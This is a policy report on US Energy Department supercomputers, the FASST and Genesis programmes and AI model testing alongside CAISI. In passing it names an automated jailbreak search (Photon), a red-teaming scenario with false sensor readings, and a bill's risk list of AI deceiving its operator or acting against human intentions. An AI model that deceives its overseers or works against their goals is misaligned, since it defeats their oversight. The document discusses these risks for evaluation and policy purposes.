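Comparing speeds across number formats can mislead even when each figure is correct. Oak Ridge's director said Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but Lux's advantage in real AI work is probably smaller, and there may be none. The article gives El Capitan's AI speed as 16.7 exaflops, which is a benchmark result, and the director seems to have compared it with Lux's theoretical peak in the shortest format. Measured speeds always fall below the peak. On Linpack, El Capitan reaches about 64 percent of its peak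 and Lux about 70 percent, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

### The claim of four zettaflops

In a May 2026 presentation on the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy said its supercomputers had more than 4 zettaflops of computing capacity (4,000 exaflops, or 4 × 10^21 operations a second) and used about 230 megawatts. According to a footnote, the total counts low-precision operations.

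At first sight that is enough to build a leading AI model very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its Grok 4 model. Dividing the operations by the speed gives

5 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^21 = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

Large training runs reach only part of a computer's theoretical peak speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish. At 30 percent of peak, the run would take about 116 hours, or just under five days.

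The Department could not do this in 2026, mainly because most of the computing did not exist yet. El Capitan led the November 2025 ranking for mixed-precision work, which is closer to AI than Linpack is, with 16.7 exaflops, ahead of Aurora and Frontier, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains 1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025). The three machines together therefore reach at most 50 exaflops. Even if their peaks were five times higher, the three machines and Lux would total less than 0.3 zettaflops, under a tenth of the claim. Equinox would add about 0.2 zettaflops.

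Most of the 4 zettaflops must therefore come from planned machines, and Solstice is almost certainly the largest of them. But the published figures for Solstice don't fit the Department's totals. Solstice was originally to use 200 megawatts and, together with Equinox, reach 2.2 zettaflops in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt*. After the switch to newer chips, NVIDIA put Solstice alone at 5 zettaflops, which is more than the 4-zettaflop total. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together draw about 90 megawatts at full load, so adding 200 for Solstice gives about 290, well above the Department's 230. The presentation does not name the machines in either total, and the two totals may not cover the same ones.

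The claim would be misleading even if every machine were running. GPUs that train a model together exchange results constantly, so a single run can't easily be spread across Illinois, Tennessee and California on three makers' chips. Scientists and weapons designers also need the machines for other work. If the total is in FP4, it overstates training speed, since developers mostly train in FP8 or longer formats, and Lux's peak speed in FP8 is half its peak in FP4.

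At 30 percent of its FP8 peak, Lux does 6 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2.6 years with nobody else using the machine. Solstice, as first planned, could finish the same run in just under three weeks, assuming its speed also halves in FP8.

Private companies have already built at that scale. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on a single cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Abilene, Texas. That is about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux has. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The 230 megawatts for all the machines in the Department's total is about a quarter of that.

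### Testing needs far less computing than training

A tester only has to run the model, not build it, but must run it many times in a place secure enough for the questions, the answers and the model itself. Developers train on tens of thousands of GPUs at once to finish in months, but testers can easily split a test into separate conversations and run them on separate nodes that don't need to communicate.

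A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), each stored in 8 bits, takes up about one terabyte. A Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, about 2.3 terabytes in all, so a single node could hold the model and still have room for the conversations. Lux has more than 500 nodes. If each of the 2,430 runs in the Stormbreaker example occupied one node for an hour, 500 nodes would finish in about five hours. The test would use 2,430 node-hours, less than 0.1 percent of Lux's 3.5 million a year.

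A thorough evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which takes more computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning the same trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, which ten Lux nodes at 30 percent efficiency could do in about 14 hours. The Grok 4 training run used more than 80,000 times as many operations.

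Automated attacks also use a lot of computing. Oak Ridge's jailbreak search, Photon, occupied about 5 percent of Frontier's GPUs. Such searches are probably the best reason to use a supercomputer for AI testing, if they find attacks that a smaller search would miss.

So the existing machines suit testing much better than training, but testing rarely needs a machine so large. A company or agency can run most evaluations on a few racks of modern GPUs. Grading is more often the bottleneck than computing power, as with Photon. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, described a similar problem to MeriTalk after his team connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites software, to Frontier. He said AI produces so many ideas that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it".

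A supercomputer's chips can also slow a test down. Developers tune the software that runs their models for particular hardware, often NVIDIA's. Frontier, El Capitan and Lux use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, so a developer might have to adapt its software before the model ran well on them, which could take up much of a 30-day window before release. Models built for NVIDIA hardware avoid this problem on Venado, which uses NVIDIA chips, and will avoid it on Equinox once that machine is running.

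Argonne has already done some of the preparation for testing open-weight models. Its inference service runs finished language models on the laboratory's own computers and gives researchers access to them much as a commercial cloud would. A tester could use such a service without installing each model separately.

### Commercial models on classified machines

Venado is the clearest example of a laboratory running a leading company's model on a classified computer. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network in 2025 and runs OpenAI's reasoning models on it for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Venado cannot reach OpenAI's servers from that network, so the models' parameters have to be stored on the machine itself. OpenAI therefore had to trust a government laboratory with a copy of a valuable product.

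At least one developer now has the route into NNSA's facilities that Biden's 2024 memorandum called for, although for research rather than testing. Venado, with about 2,500 Grace Hopper chips, has room for many copies of a large model. Weapons specialists could question one copy on nuclear subjects while their colleagues used another for physics, if OpenAI agreed and the laboratory set aside the time.

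El Capitan is much larger, but Livermore uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and NNSA relies on these simulations to judge whether old warheads still work. An AI evaluation would compete with that work for computing time. Livermore kept a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research, and it could run tests that don't involve secrets.

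NNSA tested Claude in a commercial top secret cloud without using the laboratories' supercomputers, so even secret work does not always require them. The main advantage of Venado and El Capitan is that they sit on networks built for nuclear weapons data, near the people who understand it. This matters most for tests that use Restricted Data, which the cloud may not have been approved to hold.

### How researchers get time

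On Frontier and Aurora, researchers compete for free computing time, and three programmes hand out most of it:

- INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) gives out up to 60 percent. It accepts proposals once a year from universities, companies and laboratories, and favours projects that need a large part of the machine.
- The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC, awards about 20 percent to work that serves the Department's own priorities. ASCR is the Department's office for advanced computing research.
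- Directors' discretionary time makes up the remaining 20 percent or so. The computing centres can award it at any point in the year, often for small or preparatory projects.

INCITE is a poor fit for testing new models. Researchers apply by early summer for time that starts the following January, so by the time a team could test a model announced in June, its developer might have replaced it. Evaluations also consist of many small jobs, while INCITE is meant for problems that only a very large machine can solve. It could still support AI safety research that needs many large runs and can wait, such as a study of how a model's behaviour changes during training.

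ALCC fits better in principle, because the Department sets its priorities and could make AI evaluation one of them without a new law. But ALCC also works on a yearly cycle, so only the computing time that directors allocate is flexible enough for a test in the weeks before a release. A director who gave that time to an urgent evaluation would have less for scientists trying out new software.

Researchers who get free computing time are also normally expected to publish their results, and users who want to keep theirs private pay the full cost. A developer that offers an unreleased model for testing will want secrecy at least until launch, and the government may want it for longer. Someone would then have to pay for the computing time, or the Department would need to treat the test as its own mission work.

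On Lux, by contrast, the Department reserves half the node-hours for the Genesis Mission and leaves the other half for paid use. The projects AMD names as having time on Lux involve designing fusion plants, developing materials and forecasting water supplies in the Tennessee Valley. Buyers of the paid half must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, or about 40 nodes running continuously. This minimum is some 70 times what the 2,430-run test would use, and at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour it would cost $2.8 million, more than a quarter of CAISI's yearly allocation. An agency wanting a few days on Lux would do better to persuade the Department to give it Genesis time, or to rent a commercial cloud.

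NNSA controls the classified machines separately and divides their time among the weapons laboratories' programmes. An outside agency can't apply for time on them the way a university can through INCITE. It would need NNSA as a partner and staff with the required clearances.

### What companies get for their money

The Department used to buy its supercomputers, but for Lux it adopted a partnership model in which AMD invests alongside the government. The Department of Energy (2025) presented this model as a way to build faster. Lux and Discovery together come to more than $1 billion, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*.

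In return, AMD can use the paid half of Lux to develop and test its own products, and can offer part of that time to new partners and help them tune their AI software for its chips. It also gets to demonstrate those chips publicly at a scale few customers would buy untried. The Department gives up control over half the machine. If a worrying model appeared and officials wanted all of Lux for a week of tests, they would probably have to negotiate with AMD and any partners who had booked time.

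In October 2026 NVIDIA also promised $1 billion over five years for American science, including laboratory computing. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, pointed out that this encourages the next generation of scientists to build on NVIDIA's hardware and software. Because researchers who write their programs for one company's chips find it expensive to switch, NVIDIA has a reason to subsidise machines it could otherwise sell at full price.

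Solstice relies most on private money. In October 2025 Argonne announced that Oracle would give the Department immediate access to AI computing as part of the deal, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. The supercomputing commentator Glenn Lockwood noted that it was less clear who would pay for Solstice itself. In July 2026 Argonne asked industry for ideas about a national AI supercomputing center with 100,000 GPUs, the size planned for Solstice. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). That is more than five times what Argonne spent on federal research in fiscal year 2024. Smith's *Argonne Seeks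 Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had agreed to be the anchor partner and supply the GPUs, but Argonne was still looking for others to finance and build the center.

Argonne invited outside organisations to co-fund the center or reserve capacity in it. Investors who put in $6 billion will want a return, most likely in computing time they can use or sell, and AI developers are among the most likely customers. A developer that already ran its models at Argonne could let the laboratory's scientists test them without moving them. But the laboratory would then be testing the products of a company that helped pay to run its largest computer. Argonne asked for advice on governance and on how to allocate computing time. It could reduce the conflict of interest by reserving a fixed share of that time for government tests in the original contracts.

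## The FASST proposal and the Genesis Mission

The national laboratories need funding for scientists' time if they are to test many AI models, and two large Energy Department AI programmes might have provided it. The Biden administration proposed the first, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024, but Congress never passed a bill to authorize it. The Trump administration started the second, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, and more than 15 federal agencies now take part. Both focus mainly on using AI for science. The plans for FASST also included AI safety research, but the published plans for Genesis include very little.

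### What FASST was for

David Turk, then Deputy Energy Secretary, announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), he asked people to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Turk was describing a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

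Lockwood lists four pillars of the initiative: data, computing, models and applications. Laboratories would first organise their experimental results so that a model could learn from them. The Department would build supercomputers suited to AI, and its scientists would use the data and the supercomputers to train foundation models. They would then adapt those models to particular tasks, such as searching for a better battery material.

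A few weeks after the announcement, Rick Stevens, the head of computing at Argonne and one of the architects of FASST, gave the Department's computing advisers what he called a "sketch of a plan". According to the American Institute of Physics report *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), Stevens suggested 11 possible models, for subjects ranging from particle physics to the electric grid. He thought developing and evaluating each one would take around 100 people, or about 1,100 of the 2,000 extra staff he thought the whole initiative would need. He also expected the work to "completely consume" Frontier and Aurora, so the Department would have to build more machines to keep other research going.

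Stevens argued that the government had to do this because companies, though interested in science, couldn't afford to train models on the huge amounts of data that the Department's experiments produce. Companies have since put a good deal of money and technology into laboratory science, so he underestimated their interest. He may still be right about the most specialised models, which have few paying customers.

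### What FASST promised on safety

The Department published a roadmap for FASST on 16 July 2024. Its announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had "Safe, Trustworthy" in the subtitle but only one sentence on safety research. The Department expected its new data, computers and models to "provide insight into properties of AI systems at scale" and to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. It did not name a project, type of test or sum of money for this research.

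Senators Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill on 10 July to put FASST into law in more specific terms. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) contained the same four parts, but its third part was about "safe and trustworthy" models. The bill would have required the Energy Secretary to set up research across the Department on AI risks, reliability, safety and alignment within three years.

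The bill also required an AI risk programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems. As a first step, the Secretary had to draw up a classification of risks relevant to the Department's missions. It had to cover at least an AI system's ability to:

- generate classified information or help generate information about nuclear weapons;
- help create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, or threats to energy and other critical infrastructure;
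- help write malware and plan other cyberattacks;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceive its human operator or work against the operator's goals;
- act on its own in ways that conflict with human intentions.

The last two items concern how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The laboratories have published little on this subject, but they would have had a reason to hire people to study it if Congress had passed and funded the bill.

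The risk programme would also have given the Department a broader role than President Biden's Memorandum 25, which gave it the lead only on nuclear risk. Under the bill, the Energy Secretary would have run the programme across all the listed dangers and would only have had to consult the Commerce Secretary and four other officials. The Senate committee kept this arrangement in the revised bill it approved four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. But the bill gave the Department no power to make a company hand over a model, so the programme would still have depended on voluntary agreements.

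The bill's definition of a foundation model was wrong for a science programme and would have caused trouble. It defined these models partly by their ability to do well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health, or by how easily someone could modify them to do so. The bill also required the Secretary to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science. Read literally, this meant the Department had to build dangerous models and use them in open research. The drafters almost certainly borrowed the wording from Executive Order 14110, which used it to identify the commercial models that developers had to report on.

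### Why Congress did not fund FASST

FASST began without its own funding. Stevens said that Biden's 2023 executive order let the Department pursue the initiative's aims only with existing funds, and he gave no estimate of the total cost. For fiscal year 2025, the Department had requested $455 million for AI projects of all kinds, 53 percent more than the roughly $300 million it spent in 2023. The day after the roadmap's release, Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that it depended on new money from Congress.

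The bill as introduced authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization sets up the programme and often includes a recommended funding level, and a separate appropriation provides the money. So even if the bill had passed, the Department would have had to persuade a different set of committees to fund FASST each year.

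The senators' proposal did not guarantee safety any share of the $2.4 billion a year. It reserved at least 10 percent, or $240 million, for education and training, and at least another $240 million for eight or more AI research centers at the laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million. The Secretary would have divided the remainder, up to $1.92 billion, and decided how much of it went to the risk program.

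The energy committee removed the $2.4 billion from the version it sent to the full Senate on 21 November 2024, along with the minimum sums for training and for the research centers. The only money authorized in this version was a new sum for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. The committee kept the risk programme and the alignment research, and added two risks to the list: vulnerability to hackers who steal or corrupt data, and any other emerging risk the Secretary might identify. The published bill includes no reason for removing the $2.4 billion, though a bill that commits less money is usually easier to pass.

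By then the Senate had only six weeks left to act. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Manchin left the Senate at the same time. The *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now describes the bill as defunct.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) asked in September for public comments on the plan, with a November deadline. The Department's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the comment period on 13 December. President Trump took office five weeks later and revoked the executive order that Stevens had called the Department's mandate. In March 2025 Congress funded the rest of the fiscal year mostly at the previous year's levels, which left little room for a new programme.

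FASST therefore failed mainly because of timing and because its supporters never secured an appropriation. Congress never voted on the plan, so its failure is weak evidence that legislators objected to AI safety research at the laboratories. A bipartisan pair of senators had proposed that research, and the committee kept it even when removing the funding.

### The executive order behind the Genesis Mission

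Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. He compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission's central task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that joins the laboratories' supercomputers, secure commercial clouds, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories.

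A materials scientist might use such a platform in a loop. A model trained on past experiments suggests a new alloy, an AI agent plans how to make it, and a robotic laboratory produces and measures a sample. The results go back into the model to improve its next suggestion. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. The website does not explain how to measure this growth.

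Tech Policy Press reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provides general leadership of the Genesis Mission and coordinates the agencies, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the mission within his department. Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, leads the daily work.

Trump set a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed the order:

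| Deadline | The Energy Secretary's task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computing available for the mission |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
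| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the President, then every year |

The order's security clauses are meant to protect the platform. The Secretary must follow the rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, vet outside users, and control their access to data, models and computers. In agreements with companies, he must preserve the security of federal research and set clear rules on trade secrets and inventions. These are sensible precautions against theft, but even with all of them in place, a model could still give dangerous answers to an authorized user.

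The order does not require the Secretary to test AI models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section is about evaluating the mission itself. Each year the Secretary must describe the platform's status, its users, the scientific results, the partnerships with companies and any new legal powers he needs. He does not have to report accidents involving AI agents or how often the models were wrong.

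The task closest to safety is the review of robotic laboratories, which had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. Such standards could require tests of whether an AI agent keeps a furnace below a set temperature or stops when a person tells it to. They could equally cover only file formats and machine connections.

The order did not provide any money either, so Genesis, like FASST, had to start with what the Department already had. Trump made six of the order's tasks, and the order as a whole, subject to available appropriations.

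### Companies, a consortium and the first awards

In December 2025 the Department announced $320 million for projects to begin building the platform and made initial agreements with 24 companies (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Part of the money probably came from the July 2025 tax and spending law, in which Congress gave the Department $150 million for AI models trained on its scientific data. The $320 million equals about 1.5 percent of what the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent on federal research in fiscal year 2024.

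The official website lists collaborators including NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Oracle, IBM and OpenAI's government division. These companies supply most of what the platform needs, including chips, cloud computing and general-purpose models. Trump also told the Secretary to prepare standard "model-sharing agreements", which could be useful to testers. But the order doesn't require these agreements to include testing, and a company might refuse that condition if its rivals didn't accept it.

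On 9 February 2026 the Department started a consortium through which companies, universities and laboratories can find partners and funding. TechWerx, run by the research institute RTI International, administers it. The Department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists four subjects for working groups: AI model development and validation, data, computing, and robotics. In science, validation normally means checking a model's predictions against experiments. A model that predicts an alloy's strength to within 2 percent is well validated in this sense, but that check does not test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

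Zhang reported that Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, "AI is a tool, and computing is a tool in that context." Gil also said the laboratories could use far more computing power than they have.

Gil looks for problems with good "data scaling laws", meaning that a model's performance improves as its developers add data and make it larger. Suppose a model's error falls from 8 percent to 4 percent when it learns from ten times as much data. If the pattern is regular, the developers can estimate what another tenfold increase would achieve and decide whether it is worth the cost. Researchers at Brookhaven told Gil that their model for nuclear and particle physics, which drew on 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider, followed such a law.

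This is a reasonable way to choose scientific projects, but it probably works against AI safety. Testers do not have petabytes of examples of models behaving dangerously, and they can't expect a larger model to make the danger easier to measure. A proposal for AI evaluation would look weak by Gil's test even if the work were important.

### Counting the safety work in the 26 challenges

On 12 February 2026 the Department published its list of 26 scientific challenges and announced it in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The Department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each one in about a page and explains what AI would do. The table sorts the challenges by how much AI safety or evaluation work their descriptions contain, and counts each one once, in the highest row that fits.

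| What the description contains | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models for danger, or making them safer, as the main aim | 0 | None |
| Testing or red teaming of the AI tool that the challenge itself will build | 3 | Nuclear emergencies; detecting nuclear proliferation; safety paperwork at nuclear sites |
| Human review, audit records or explainable results, but no red teaming or test system | 7 | Manufacturing; nuclear power; weapons materials; designing materials; nuclear experiments; weapons design and production; tracing nuclear material |
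| None of these | 16 | All the rest, including fusion, biotechnology, the power grid and quantum computing |

The count in the third row is debatable. For example, it would include the particle accelerator challenge if plans to measure a model's uncertainty counted. The zero in the first row is much firmer, because no description presents AI safety as the problem scientists need to solve.

The three challenges in the second row are about assurance. In one, the Department wants an AI system that combines radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports during a nuclear emergency. Red teamers might feed it false sensor readings to see whether they can make it miss a real bomb or raise an alarm about a hospital's medical isotopes, which NNSA needs to know before anyone relies on the system.

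Seven of NNSA's eight challenges appear in the second or third row, compared with three of the other 18. People who handle plutonium are used to keeping records and requiring approvals, so they asked for the same from AI. The open-science descriptions include far fewer such requirements, though some of that work also puts AI in charge of physical equipment. The challenge on autonomous laboratories, for instance, would build AI directly into the running of experiments, but its description does not mention tests or human approval.

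Some of the challenges would create models that need careful testing. One proposes AI agents that invent and test new methods of purifying plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists. Another would turn eight decades of nuclear research, including classified records of weapon tests, into data that computers can search and use in simulations. NNSA's work with Anthropic was meant to keep this kind of knowledge out of a public model's answers. A model trained on the classified archive would contain those secrets, and the Department would have to control who could use it and where it was copied. The archive project's description includes access controls, but the plutonium project's description does not describe any test of the agents.

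Teams from the Department of Energy's offices and NNSA carry out the challenges under common standards and a shared schedule of milestones, according to an April 2026 fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026). If the Department chose to write safety tests, the common standards would be an efficient way to add them to all the projects at once.

### More agencies, and NIST's part

In summer 2026 Genesis expanded beyond the Energy Department. NASA, the Defense Department, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and NIST were among the agencies that joined, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The number of challenges rose to 33. The Department also launched the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and supercomputers across the laboratories, and gave 342 organizations access in the first funding round. The cloud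 was probably its response to the August deadline for a working platform.

The Department and its laboratories lead 87 projects, and other agencies, universities and companies lead the rest. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to study the gases that escape when it turns nuclear waste into glass, so that the process can run longer without stopping. Oak Ridge is using AI to design fusion power plants. Both projects are typical of the applied science that Genesis funds.

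GovCIO Media puts the research investment behind the expanded mission at roughly $5 billion. The article does not break this down by year or agency, and much of it may be for research that the agencies would have funded anyway. The total can't be compared directly with the $2.4 billion a year in the FASST bill, which was meant to be new money for one department.

The expanded list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, groups the 33 challenges under health, industry, infrastructure, discovery and national threats. None of the titles mentions testing AI models. "Early Detection and Attribution of Biological Threats" is about finding dangerous organisms, and "Software Understanding for National Security" sounds like a project to use AI to examine ordinary software. Homeland Security's research directorate, which joined in July, aims to do that. The challenge on safety paperwork at nuclear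 sites, one of the three that called for testing, no longer has its own title. The Department may have merged it into a broader challenge on nuclear design and production.

NIST's part comes closest to evaluation. NIST aims to develop AI agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks. Through centers it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, it will evaluate mainly how well agents protect electric grids, telephone networks, water systems and hospitals.

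That is useful safety work in the everyday sense, similar to what Livermore built Stormbreaker to do. It brings NIST, which houses the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI, into a programme the Energy Department leads. But GovCIO Media does not mention CAISI in connection with the new work, so the work does not make Genesis a route for testing frontier models before release.

### What Genesis kept from FASST and what it dropped

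Genesis keeps most of the scientific content of FASST. Both centre on the 17 laboratories, their data and their supercomputers, and the main products of both are foundation models for particular fields of science. The table compares the two.

| | FASST, as the Senate bill described it | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Bill that Congress never passed | Executive order, in force |
| Leadership | Energy Secretary | Energy Secretary and the President's science adviser |
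| Data and computing | Scientific training data, new AI supercomputers, testbeds | Shared platform with federal data, laboratory machines and commercial clouds |
| Models | Foundation models for science, energy and security | The same, plus AI agents and robotic laboratories |
| Research on AI safety and alignment | Required within three years | Not mentioned in the order |
| Evaluation of AI risks | Programme covering weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy | None in the order |
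| People | At least 500 new researchers | Fellowships, internships and apprenticeships |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year at first, then no stated sum | $320 million in first awards; roughly $5 billion across agencies |

The Genesis Mission has two advantages over FASST. It was actually established, and its projects have had funding since its first month. It also involves agencies outside the Energy Department. Trump's science adviser can ask the Defense Department or NASA to coordinate their research with it, which a bill about the Energy Department could not have achieved.

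Genesis dropped the study of AI as a possible source of danger. In June 2026 Trump gave Genesis a national-security task through NSPM-11, but that task is to apply AI to security missions. Genesis also uses AI agents in work on weapons materials, nuclear sites and power grids. Officials might argue that a science programme should do science and that other agencies already test models, but a separate agency that tests chatbots before release would not find out how Genesis's agents behave in that work.

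Neither programme has had a budget line for safety research on frontier models. The FASST bill required the research but reserved no money for it, and its supporters never obtained any. Genesis has not set money aside for it either, in its order, its challenges or its announced funding totals. The laboratories' testing has instead relied on NNSA's budget and staff, the Department's cybersecurity office, and research funds that Los Alamos controls.

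### How Genesis could still pay for testing

The Energy Secretary could change this without a new law. Trump told him to update the list of challenges every year, in consultation with the science adviser, to reflect "emerging national needs". If the Secretary added a challenge on measuring the dangerous abilities of AI models, participating agencies would have to use the platform for research on it, within their budgets. He controls the Genesis half of the computing time on Lux, and he could ask companies for access to their models through their agreements with the mission.

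A pilot costing $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's entire allocation, would equal only about 3 percent of the first $320 million in Genesis awards. That money could pay for a biology trial much larger than the ten-person one at Los Alamos, or for cleared specialists to grade answers about weapons. Officials would have to take it from fusion or materials projects, which have laboratory directors and companies to argue for them.

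Congress could also reserve money for testing in its spending bills for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. It had not yet finished them and faced a deadline of 11 December, according to AIP. The administration chose the seven extra challenges to match its research priorities for fiscal year 2028, so its budget request for that year, normally due in early 2027, is the next obvious chance to include AI evaluation. The Department of Energy's anniversary publicity, *One Year of the Genesis Mission*, describes the first year as one of building capabilities, partnerships and a national community to harness what it now calls Super Intelligence.

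## How the Energy Department's testing overlaps with CAISI's

By May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models on an allocation of about $10 million a year. The Energy Department has far more scientists, computers and secure buildings, but its public record of testing frontier models consists of NNSA's work with Anthropic and a few laboratory experiments. The two departments divided the testing between them in 2024. Since then each has kept its own relations with AI companies, and in 2026 the White House took much tighter control of CAISI. The two testers rely on each other, duplicate each other's work or compete, depending on the danger they are testing for.

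### How a model reaches CAISI

CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Their main term was access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier ones to match Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

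These five developers make most of the strongest American models, so CAISI probably has wider access than any other civilian agency. The companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. CAISI shares information with the developer, which can fix a problem before release but isn't required to.

The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company or subject, and CAISI may have counted a model twice if it tested the model before and after release. Forty evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements is about two a month. If CAISI had $10 million a year throughout, it received about $17.5 million, or less than $440,000 per evaluation, and that money also had to cover its work on standards and guidelines. That budget probably allows automated tests and some expert red teaming, but few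 experiments with human volunteers.

CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. In November 2025, for example, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. The national laboratories can download the same models, and Oak Ridge could attack them with Photon, its jailbreak search, without needing permission. CAISI's advantage in access therefore applies only to models whose weights companies don't release.

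NIST wrote that the 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments". Lutnick had limited CAISI to unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably have to supply the secure network and most of the cleared testers for a classified test, and the Energy Department is one of the few that could.

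### The 2024 memorandum between the departments

The Energy Department's under secretaries for science and for nuclear security, and the director of NIST, signed an agreement on testing between 22 July and 22 August 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the work by danger:

- On nuclear and radiological threats, the Energy Department leads both classified and unclassified evaluations.
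- On chemical and biological threats, Commerce leads the unclassified evaluations. The Energy Department also performs evaluations, both classified and unclassified, but neither department leads the classified ones.
- On cyberattacks, models that act on their own and loss of control over AI, Commerce leads the unclassified evaluations. The Energy Department has no assigned role.

Under this division the departments overlap only on chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department named classified evaluations of those two risks as a key focus when it announced the agreement in October 2024 (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). This was sensible because CAISI led the unclassified work and the laboratories had the cleared chemists and biologists. Neither department has since published anything that shows how far the work got.

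Commerce also took on negotiating with AI companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. Developers would not have to bargain with two agencies, and the laboratories would get models they might never get by themselves. But the Energy Department already had direct arrangements with developers. NNSA's formal partnership with Anthropic dated from February 2024, and Los Alamos announced its biology study with OpenAI that July, the month the first official signed the agreement. These arrangements did not breach the agreement, because it left both departments free to work with other organisations.

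In return, the Energy Department agreed to tell Commerce about its testing facilities and to make its "best effort" to meet requests for time on supercomputers and cloud systems. It also offered to brief Commerce staff on the conclusions of classified tests if they had the right clearances and a need to know. A cleared CAISI official could thus learn that a model had worried NNSA's specialists without seeing the questions that exposed the problem, but could not easily pass the warning on to colleagues or the public.

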